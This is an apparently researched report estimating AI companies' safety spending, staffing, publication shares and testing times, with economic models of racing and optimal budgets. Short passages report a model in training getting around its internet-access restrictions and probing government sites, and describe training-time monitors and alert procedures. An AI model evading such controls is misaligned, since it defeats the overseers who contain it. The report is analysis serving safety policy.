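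OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, replied publicly that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and emphasised testing models under development over theories about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes include no figure for compute.

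Denain and Wu estimate that each percentage point of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 was worth about $50 million. At that rate, 20 percent would have been worth $1 billion, or $40 million for each of the team's 25 members. The pledge was for less than that, because it was based on 2023 compute, but a team of that size might still have struggled to use it all well. That would justify increasing the team's compute gradually, but not refusing its requests while it had far less than the promised amount.

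The 1 to 2 percent covers only one team, so it is a minimum for OpenAI's whole safety effort at the time. The episode is better evidence that such promises are hard to verify, because OpenAI gave no formula for calculating the 20 percent and no outsider could check whether the team received it.

### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the monitored inference compute, and said that the figure varies substantially between tasks. Inference means running a model, including the many trial runs that some kinds of training require. A spokesperson said that the cost of monitoring comes from internal research and that customers won't pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

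Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of all its R&D compute, whereas OpenAI's 20 percent is the compute that monitoring adds to the inference being monitored, so the two figures are not comparable. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute is monitored. If monitored inference is a tenth of the compute OpenAI would otherwise use, monitoring takes about 2 percent of the new total, and if it is half, about 9 percent. Anthropic also excluded its safety classifiers, a similar ongoing use of compute, so counting OpenAI's monitoring would raise OpenAI's safety share relative to Anthropic's merely because the definitions differ.

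Safety research produces lasting knowledge, but monitoring mainly reduces the danger from models that are currently running, and OpenAI has to pay for it again with every run. A planner would count both as safety effort, but spending on one does not replace spending on the other.

### From a share to dollars

Converting Anthropic's share into money requires knowing what the company spends on R&D compute. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It took Anthropic's figures from press reports and the other two companies' figures from their Hong Kong IPO filings.

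| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

None of these categories lists safety separately. If Anthropic's 6 percent share had been the same in 2025, its safety research would have used $246 million of compute that year.

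Anthropic's costs have since grown greatly. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, You finds, which includes the week that the 6 percent figure covers. R&D's share of that $10 billion has to be estimated. In 2025, R&D took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. For the first half of 2026, Gan cites 73 percent from the company's accounts, which is a reasonable high figure because it includes compute for free users.

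R&D compute was therefore about $6.0 billion to $7.3 billion for the quarter, and 6 percent of that is $360 million to $440 million. The table below multiplies the quarterly sums by four. Its last row also counts mixed work as safety, using the invented 10 percent from the first section.

| Case | R&D compute a year | Safety share | Safety compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.1 billion | 6% | $0.25 billion |
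| Late 2026, R&D is 60% of compute spending | $24 billion | 6% | $1.4 billion |
| Late 2026, R&D is 73% | $29 billion | 6% | $1.8 billion |
| Late 2026, R&D is 73%, mixed work included | $29 billion | 16% | $4.7 billion |

Estimates of Anthropic's safety spending for late 2026 range from $1.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year. Uncertainty about the company's accounts changes the estimate by about a fifth, while the way mixed work is counted can nearly triple it, so better financial disclosure alone would not settle the amount. All the figures assume that an hour of computing costs the same whoever uses it. If safety researchers mostly get older and cheaper chips, the true amounts are lower.

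Even the low estimate is more than three times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023, which You puts at $433 million. Whether this growth makes AI safer depends on how safety research works. In Gan's model, spending a constant share of the budget on safety doesn't speed up learning, however large the budget becomes. If the number of experiments matters more than the share, Anthropic's safety researchers can do far more than they could in 2023.

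Gan's figures for safety are shares of all compute, including the compute used to serve customers. The 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic uses for safety is about 3.6 to 4.4 percent of all its compute, which is below the 5 percent that Gan assumes for labs racing at full speed.

The same percentage amounts to much less money at smaller companies. Denain and Wu put a year's R&D compute at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, over periods that ended in 2025. Both are less than the $246 million estimated above for Anthropic's safety research alone. At a 6 percent share, MiniMax would spend about $8 million and Z.ai $13 million. Small developers can use what larger ones publish about safety, but they still have to test and protect their own models, and a thorough test costs them no less than it costs a large company.

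Epoch AI limited its breakdown to three companies with enough available data. The three do not include Google, Meta or xAI. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. They expect better data if Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX sell shares to the public.

### What a compute budget leaves out

Some safety measures delay a company's work instead of using its chips. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It said its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The share of computing power or money spent on safety does not capture such delays.

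Other measures cost sales. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's list of steps that had hurt Anthropic commercially, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Pricing them would require estimating how many customers the company lost and how much of that loss it would have accepted anyway for commercial or political reasons.

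Salaries for safety staff are easier to estimate than compute and may cost as much. Anthropic's $2.9 billion of other costs in 2025 included staff. If a tenth of that went to safety, it would add $290 million, more than the estimated $246 million for compute. Anthropic's total safety spending would then depend at least as much on how many people work on safety as on how many chips they use.

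## How many people and papers are devoted to safety, and who else pays?

By a newspaper columnist's rough estimate, about 370 people worked full-time on safety at four leading AI companies in early 2026, or 3.4 percent of their combined staff. The whole field, including charities, universities and governments, had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences rose from under 1 percent in 2020 to more than 6 percent in 2025. All these figures depend heavily on how each source defines safety work.

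### Staff

The company estimate comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, in which Olson (2026) writes that the people working on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the summary, the column doesn't define "safety". The total could change a lot depending on whether it includes alignment researchers, content moderators and policy staff.

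Companies also vary widely around the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, likewise found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers charity, puts the whole field at a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The newest detailed list, from September 2025, has the equivalent of 620 full-time workers at technical research groups, up from about 300 in 2022, and 489 at groups that work on policy, forecasting and advocacy, up from about 100. Its compiler searched for organisations, then estimated each one's safety staff from its website and research output.

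OpenAI has 15 technical and 10 policy staff on that list, an eighth of the 200 in the press reports. Six months of hiring can't explain most of the difference. The list covers teams that do safety research or policy full-time, whereas the 200 presumably include many people who test products and build filters against misuse.

The list overcounts some safety researchers and misses others. One research group appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The list also counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thinks only about a quarter of them deal with the risks of advanced AI. It leaves out academics who study how models fail but call themselves language-model researchers, and it covers few Chinese institutes.

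Counts based on job titles also miss some of the safety work inside companies. Rohin Shah, who leads the team for alignment and the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the team's main difficulty is now building known safety measures into Gemini, the company's main model, rather than finding good ideas. He said the measures must not harm the model's speed, its handling of different languages or any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. The team therefore needs more software engineers than before, and a search for "safety researcher" would miss some of them. Shah's account also suggests that hiring more researchers would help less than the headcounts imply, since the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

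The share of AI companies' staff who work on safety is harder to interpret than the number, because these companies are hiring many salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 7 percent of OpenAI's open jobs and 12 percent of Anthropic's in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 28 and 31 percent respectively. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 34 of them in safety, and hires another 1,000. If 7 percent of the new staff are researchers and a fifth of those work on safety, the safety team grows to 48 people, but its share of staff falls from 3.4 to 2.4 percent.

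Safety's share of research staff is a better guide than its share of all staff to how a company balances safety against capabilities, because salespeople don't make a model more capable. If a fifth of the employees in Olson's count were researchers, including all the safety staff, the 3.4 percent of employees who worked on safety would make up 17 percent of the researchers.

AI safety jobs are hard to compare with green jobs, though supporters of more safety work sometimes compare the field with climate policy. Britain alone had the equivalent of about 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, more than 600 times the worldwide AI safety count. But many green workers install or run equipment that others invented, while most people on the AI safety list do research or policy work. A fairer comparison would add the engineers and security staff who put AI safeguards into practice, but nobody has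 counted them across the industry.

### What companies publish

Publications are easier to count because they are public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The study used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. It counted a title as safety if the probability of safety was at least about one half, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety titles over time.

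Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The study concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that a newcomer judging by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. It also offers a more innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline, which is that the teams behind products such as Claude Code have started to publish more.

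A simpler problem with the Anthropic result is that the company puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the study did not search. Readers soon listed 15 examples. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share to 57 percent. The omission could also create a false downward trend if Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to the separate site over time. OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025, so future counts of its main blog may have the same flaw.

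The three collections also differ in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose a few results for their blogs, and OpenAI seems to be more selective, while DeepMind's index includes ordinary research papers. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its papers even if its Gemini teams take as much care as their rivals. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one extra safety post raises a typical year's share by around 17 percentage points.

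Secrecy distorts all such counts, including those of papers. Leading developers rarely publish research that would help rivals improve their models, but they share safety findings more freely. Safety's share of publications is therefore likely to be higher than its share of the work. Its share of publications can also rise without any additional safety research if a company stops publishing its capability results.

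### Safety at the big conferences

Two larger counts cover the whole research field instead of single companies. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. A public tracker did the same for 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety share, ten conferences | Safety share, three conferences |
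|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | no figure | 8.3% |

Bengio and colleagues first estimated in 2023 that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The estimate fits that year's figures but is now out of date, at least for these conferences. Citing it as a current measure of neglect understates safety's share by a factor of two or more.

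The two counts match closely, but they may share the same mistakes because both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety. Silva did check the results with a model from another family, which made the same initial decision to keep or drop a paper in 98 percent of cases. Where the two models gave different labels, a human reader agreed with the original model 73 percent of the time.

Silva's main concern is that the definition of safety excludes most research on discrimination, which it places under ethics. The definition covers the alignment, understanding and security of highly capable systems. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its title or abstract, and only 11 percent mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups. A social planner would count those harms too, and if ethics papers counted as safety, the 2025 share would be 12.4 percent instead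 of 6.4.

The share relevant to catastrophic risk may be much smaller. Only 28 of Silva's safety papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about dangerous-capability tests, biological risks, scheming (an AI system that hides its aims) or control (limiting the damage such a system could do). The tracker lists 101 papers in the same four groups, or 4.3 percent of its safety total. It includes 2026 but covers fewer conferences, so classifying papers by topic seems less reliable than counting them overall.

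These low figures probably understate the work on catastrophes, because companies and testing groups often publish it in reports and blog posts, which conference counts miss. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in both counts and could help researchers detect a dangerous system. In both counts, about a fifth of the papers concern alignment training, some of which also makes models more useful. Anthropic left work with this dual benefit out of its compute figure, so its 6 percent and the conference share of 6 percent measure different things.

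### Who writes the papers

Much of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety groups. The tracker searched the safety papers for ties to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of nine papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers it could search did, so the share without one rose from 44 to 84 percent. The 84 percent figure is somewhat too high, because the search covered only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgments.

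Counting these outside authors could change the estimate of the field's size. If each of the 804 papers without a link took one person-year of work in total, that would equal about 800 full-time workers, more than the 620 on the technical staff list. Even at half a person-year per paper, the list would miss about 400 workers, except for the few whose university groups it includes.

An organisation's paper count also depends on the rule for assigning papers to it. DeepMind employees wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42 of them by the tracker's rule. Crediting the company with all 107 includes work that universities mostly did, while the count of 42 omits the time its staff spent helping on papers led by others.

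### One developer, four shares

The imaginary developer from the first section shows how much the measures can differ. It has 150 safety workers among its 1,000 research staff, and safety uses 4 percent of its R&D compute. Suppose it also employs 4,000 people in sales, engineering and administration, and publishes 100 papers a year. Because it keeps most capability findings secret, 60 of those papers are about safety.

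| Measure | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Publications | 60% |
| Research staff | 15% |
| R&D compute | 4% |
| All staff | 3% |

This developer would look 20 times as committed to safety if outsiders counted its papers instead of its employees. A planner estimating its safety spending would need the number of safety staff, their cost and the dollar value of their compute, and the share of its papers that are about safety would add almost nothing to the estimate.

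### Money from outside the companies

About 1,000 of the 1,100 people on the 2025 list work outside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If each costs $250,000 a year, which is a guess, their employers spend about $250 million a year on staff. Anthropic's safety research alone uses $1.4 billion or more of compute a year, by the estimates in the previous section. Outside groups also pay for compute and grants, but they would have to spend several times as much on these as on staff to match Anthropic.

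Government bodies employ about an eighth of the people on the list, which includes 75 staff at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff costs understate what a regulator contributes, because companies bear most of the cost of following its rules. Staff costs also leave out any research that an institute pays universities to do.

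Open Philanthropy is the charitable funder acknowledged most often in the tracker's safety papers. It appears in 120 of them, about 5 percent of the total, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Universities, public science funders and companies outside the tracker's list probably pay for much of the remaining research, and their spending rarely appears in lists of AI safety grants.

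OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, could soon become a larger source of funding. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the Foundation had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not say how much each area would get. If a quarter of the first billion went to AI safety, that $250 million would equal the estimated annual staff cost of the whole field outside the four developers. Adding it to the staff cost would count some of the money twice, since grants often pay the salaries of people already on the list.

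Company grant programmes can be far smaller. OpenAI set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, so it had less than $2,000 per application.

Larger funders would have people to hire. Fellowships that train newcomers in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers on the 2025 list. If a fifth of the graduates found full-time safety jobs, the field would grow by around 40 percent. At $250,000 a person, employing them would cost $100 million to $125 million a year.

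## How long are models tested, and how long should they be?

For a developer, the main drawback of testing is the time it takes. In 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had cut testing before release from months to days. A few days may be enough for a fairly harmless model with good tests, so this cut alone doesn't prove that testing is too short. A dangerous model may need more than several months.

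### When to stop

A planner keeps testing as long as another day prevents more expected harm than a day's delay costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, each day of testing has a 5 percent chance of finding it, and the developer then fixes it at once. Delay costs society $25 million a day because customers have to keep using the older model.

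If the flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion and the first day of testing prevents $50 million of it. Each later day prevents 5 percent less than the day before, since testers may already have found the flaw. The 14th day prevents $25.7 million and the 15th would prevent $24.4 million, so the planner releases the model after 14 days. If the flaw would cause $1 trillion of harm, the planner tests for 104 days. Each doubling of the harm adds only 13 or 14 days of testing.

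The quality of the tests matters too:

| Chance per day of finding the flaw | Testing time, $10 billion harm | Testing time, $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 368 days |
| 5% | 14 days | 104 days |
| 20% | 10 days | 30 days |

At the 5 percent rate, a developer that can lose at most $10 billion would test for 14 days in both cases, which is 90 days too few when $1 trillion is at stake. Competition can shorten testing further. If customers would leave for a rival, each day of delay might cost the developer $40 million, and the developer would stop testing after five days. The planner would ignore most of that extra cost, because the rival gains what the developer loses.

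Deciding one day at a time whether to keep testing works only if each day of testing is worth less than the last. If testers need weeks to learn how to bring out a model's full abilities, the first days may find nothing, and a planner who looked only one day ahead would stop too soon.

### Releasing first to avoid being second

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fear of coming second can make a firm release an AI even when it expects to lose by doing so. The first of two firms to deploy pays an entry cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and earns a prize *V*, of which the other firm gets a share *S*. Otherwise both firms lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

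first firm = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second firm = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A firm deploys once going first pays more than going second. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the decision. The table gives the smallest prize that triggers deployment when the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), with an entry cost of 1, a 90 percent chance of safety and a loss of 100 per firm.

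| Who decides | Formula | Smallest prize |
|---|---|---|
| A firm afraid of coming second | *I*/π | 1.1 |
| A firm that deploys only if it expects a profit | (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π | 12.2 |
| A planner who counts both firms' losses | (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π | 23.3 |

If the prize is 5, a firm deploys even though it expects to lose 6.5, because it expects to lose 10 if its rival deploys first. Doubling the loss to 200 raises the planner's threshold to 45.6 but leaves the frightened firm's at 1.1. If the loss stays at 100 but people outside the two firms would lose another 800, the planner's threshold is 112.

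A firm's confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse. A firm that believes its AI is 90 percent safe and its rival's is 89 percent safe would deploy even if the prize were zero, because it thinks going first reduces its expected loss by 1, which covers the entry cost.

The model also links safety to research time, so its thresholds can be converted into days. The conversion here is new. Suppose the prize is 20 and each day of research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. The firms deploy after one day, when the AI is 5 percent safe. The planner's threshold is 91 percent, which takes 48 days to reach. This is a minimum, because deploying at the threshold is only no worse than never deploying. If each day of delay lowers the planner's payoff by 0.1, the planner does best to wait 92 days, until the AI is 99 percent safe.

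This result depends on the assumption that a firm's rival would deploy an equally risky AI if the firm held back. If the rival would keep testing instead, waiting would avoid some of the danger, so the possible loss would affect the firm's decision. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That study covers firms deciding whether to start a race, while the preemption model begins with the race under way.

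The size of this gap also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the second firm gets 40 percent of the prize, the firms' threshold rises from 1.1 to 5.6, and at about 48 percent it reaches the planner's 23.3. So far, the AI market has not been close to winner-takes-all. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion for OpenAI and over $11.5 billion for Anthropic, so OpenAI earned about 37 percent of their combined total. The gains from advanced AI might be divided much less evenly.

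As one remedy, the paper proposes that each firm post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The paper sets the deposit at twice *D*, the cost of global ruin, or 200 in the example, and concedes that no firm could post that much. But in its equations, the firm loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10 percent of the time. If the firm forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, as the paper proposes, a deposit of 20 would deter it just as much.

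### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that they had six months to test it, and that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. Some testers of o3, a model due out that month, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

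METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems act on their own, also tested o3 before its release. It wrote that it had tested the model over a relatively short time and that more effort might have drawn out stronger performance.

A short test can still find something important. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI based this on internal evaluations over "the past few days" and expert assessments. It then expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Showing that a model is safe takes longer than finding a warning sign, because testers have to rule out many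 ways it could fail.

Outside testers have no guaranteed minimum testing time. When OpenAI described its new safeguards later that month, it said it intended to involve external organizations but did not say how much time they would get.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt that affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety, and notes that OpenAI had committed in its own policy to pause once a model crossed the critical threshold.

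The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

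OpenAI did not give a figure for the "great cost" of its new security measures, but its revenue gives a sense of scale. 刘 reports that quarterly revenue grew by $1 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. If a two-week pause delayed all such growth by two weeks, the company would take in about $150 million less each quarter until it caught up, or roughly $600 million less over a year. A planner would accept that cost if the pause lowered the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points.

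The real cost could be lower than the estimate. 刘 reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later ones. Some customers would also switch to Anthropic, which hurts OpenAI more than it hurts society. But the cost could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out idle chips and the engineers' time.

OpenAI's decision to end the second pause depended on evidence instead of a set date. It would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap and trying again to break its own defences. This resembles the planner's rule, except that the company judged the evidence itself and gave no public estimate of the risk or of how much would be lost by waiting. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's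 internal system. If these already existed on October 1, the company resumed training before its checks had caught them.

Neither pause fits the preemption model well, since OpenAI stopped while its main rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. But two weeks may cost little in a market where the runner-up still earns billions, and a company whose models break into other firms' systems bears part of the damage itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because a training run went badly, and 刘 also quotes online sceptics who suspect that safety could become a cover story.

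### A government review of up to 30 days

A White House framework discussed in the summer of 2026 would give federal officials up to 30 days to review certain advanced models before wider release, according to MINT Research, a newsletter on AI research and policy. At the invented rate of $25 million a day, a full 30-day review would cost $750 million per model.

If reviewers had a 5 percent chance per day of finding the flaw, 30 days would prevent about 79 percent of the expected harm. For a flaw that would do $10 billion of damage, the benefit would be $785 million, barely more than the cost, and a 14-day review would be better. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the benefit would be $78.5 billion, and the planner would want to continue reviewing well past day 30. A fixed period is therefore too long for some models and too short for others. The words "up to" let officials finish early, but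 they would still need a way to extend the review of a dangerous model.

If every firm must go through the same review period, no firm falls behind its competitors by waiting. The delay also doesn't add up across models if developers can train the next model while officials review the last one. A training pause, by contrast, delays every later model that depends on the paused work.

A review before release would not have prevented the September incident, which happened during training. Stricter federal restrictions also seem unlikely under the current administration. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI, by contrast, expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

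### Why counting days can mislead

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing could be right in principle, because a developer with much better tests can spend less time on them and still release a safer model. In the $1 trillion example, raising the daily chance of finding the flaw from 5 to 20 percent cuts the planner's testing time from 104 days to 30. The chance of releasing the model with the flaw still falls, from 0.05 to 0.01 percent.

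Automated tests can all share the same blind spot, so running more of them doesn't always make testing better. OpenAI's safety argument for the run that went wrong in September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Repeating tests that relied on the same assumption would not have revealed the gap.

Much of the checking now happens during training, before the pre-release testing period begins. OpenAI's monitoring programs inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. A company could do months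 of such work and still report only a week of testing before release.

Testing also continues after release. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some models to selected partners first. This lets the companies look for problems while few people can use the model. Customers then lose less from a delay, so a planner would accept a longer trial. But a limited release offers little protection against a disaster that a single user could cause or one that starts inside the company.

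The share of known flaws that testers find would be a more useful figure than the number of days they spend testing. Suppose a developer secretly planted 50 flaws in test versions of a model and its testers found 40 in two weeks. That implies a detection rate of about 11 percent a day, and at that rate the planner in the $1 trillion example would test for 53 days. Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the right testing time would probably be longer.

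## How large is the gap when actual effort is set against the optimum?

Under plausible assumptions, the gap between actual and optimal spending on AI safety could be anywhere from zero to $2.5 trillion a year. Under middle assumptions, it is about $220 billion, or 0.7 percent of US GDP, and optimal spending is about 33 times what developers and charities spend now. The best-known assessments imply ratios in the thousands, mainly because they compare high estimates of the optimum with outdated or narrow counts of actual spending.

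### Where the published verdicts come from

Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal" because a planner would give up 10 percent of consumption every year, whereas only about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022, about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and safety accounts for 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. They don't give a ratio, but 10 percent of US consumption in 2023 was about $1.9 trillion, roughly 38,000 times the $50 million.

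The spending figure is six years old, and the 10 percent ceiling on spending assumes that an AI takeover will happen. Replacing that assumption with Yann LeCun's low estimate of the risk gives a ceiling of about $27 billion a year for the United States. If the 37 percent limit from computer security also holds, the optimal budget is at most $10 billion a year, which developers and charities may already be spending. There may therefore be no gap on the most sceptical view that Growiec and Prettner consider.

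Impatient_Longtermist (2025), a pseudonymous forum writer, claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that the optimum is more than 1,000 times actual spending. The post converts Jones's optimum of 1 to 8 percent of US GDP to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, then divides by global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 to get a factor of 3,000 to 15,000. The upper dollar figure is a mistake, since 8 percent of GDP would be $2.3 trillion. More importantly, the 1 to 8 percent comes from the version of Jones's model that counts one year of cost against ten years of benefit.

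Tsoy comes closest to finding no gap, but only for ordinary errors and only among firms that build products on a shared AI model. The supplier of that AI model may still underinvest in safety. In Tsoy's main economic model, the supplier bears none of the accident costs and invests only because a safer product earns it higher fees. Tsoy doesn't put either result in dollars.

### Comparing like with like

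One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion, which is more than the $285.9 billion that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports for all US private investment in AI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total costs that year were $9.7 billion. No developer could pay for a national optimum, so the gap doesn't measure how much more any company could do. Most of the money would have to come from governments, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The US government has little experience of spending this much on AI. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants, for all purposes, between 2013 and 2024.

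Jones's optimum also covers anything that makes extinction less likely. One of his scenarios is an AI-designed virus, so a planner would count vaccines, disease monitoring and the cost of delays as well as AI research. The forum post's $100 million is too small to include much of this. OpenAI's two-week training pause alone could have cost the company roughly $600 million in revenue over a year. Counting actual effort more fully would shrink the gap. Including more dangers would widen it again, since Jones leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as the mass unemployment and concentration of political power that Lashkari mentions.

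The share of its budget that a company spends on safety is a poor guide to the value of its next safety dollar. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes companies that fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings them the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent elsewhere. A company might reach that point with 2 percent of its budget in safety or with 20 percent. In either case, the next dollar spent on safety could still be worth far more to the public than to the company.

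### What developers and charities spend

The $100 million figure is far out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of charitable funders, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The totals count a little money twice because some funders give through others.

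Companies spend more on safety than charities do, but only Anthropic has published a figure that can be used to estimate its safety compute. The middle and broad counts below assume that OpenAI and Google each spend as much on safety compute as Anthropic does, which is a guess. The broad count also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. All three counts assume that each of the roughly 370 safety staff at four leading companies costs $1 million.

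| Billions of dollars a year | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI's and Google's safety compute | not counted | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Company safety staff | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Charitable grants | 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Adding the staff of government institutes would raise each total by only about $35 million.

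### Three cases

The optimum in each case below comes from the exponential curve used earlier for computer security. Let *H* be the cost of halving the risk that money can remove, and *L* the expected loss from that risk. The best ten-year budget is then

*H* × log₂(0.69 × *L* / *H*)

The middle case uses the earlier figures of $17 trillion for *L* and $500 billion for *H*. The planner therefore buys about 4.6 halvings for $2.3 trillion, or $228 billion a year. All three cases are new calculations that assume half of the risk can be removed.

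| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk over ten years, without safety work | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of halving the removable risk | $35 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| Value of a life | $7 million | $10 million | $14.2 million |
| Optimum, per year | $16 billion | $228 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Actual effort, per year | $16 billion | $7 billion | $2.3 billion |
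| Gap, per year | about 0 | $221 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Optimum divided by actual effort | 1 | 33 | 1,100 |

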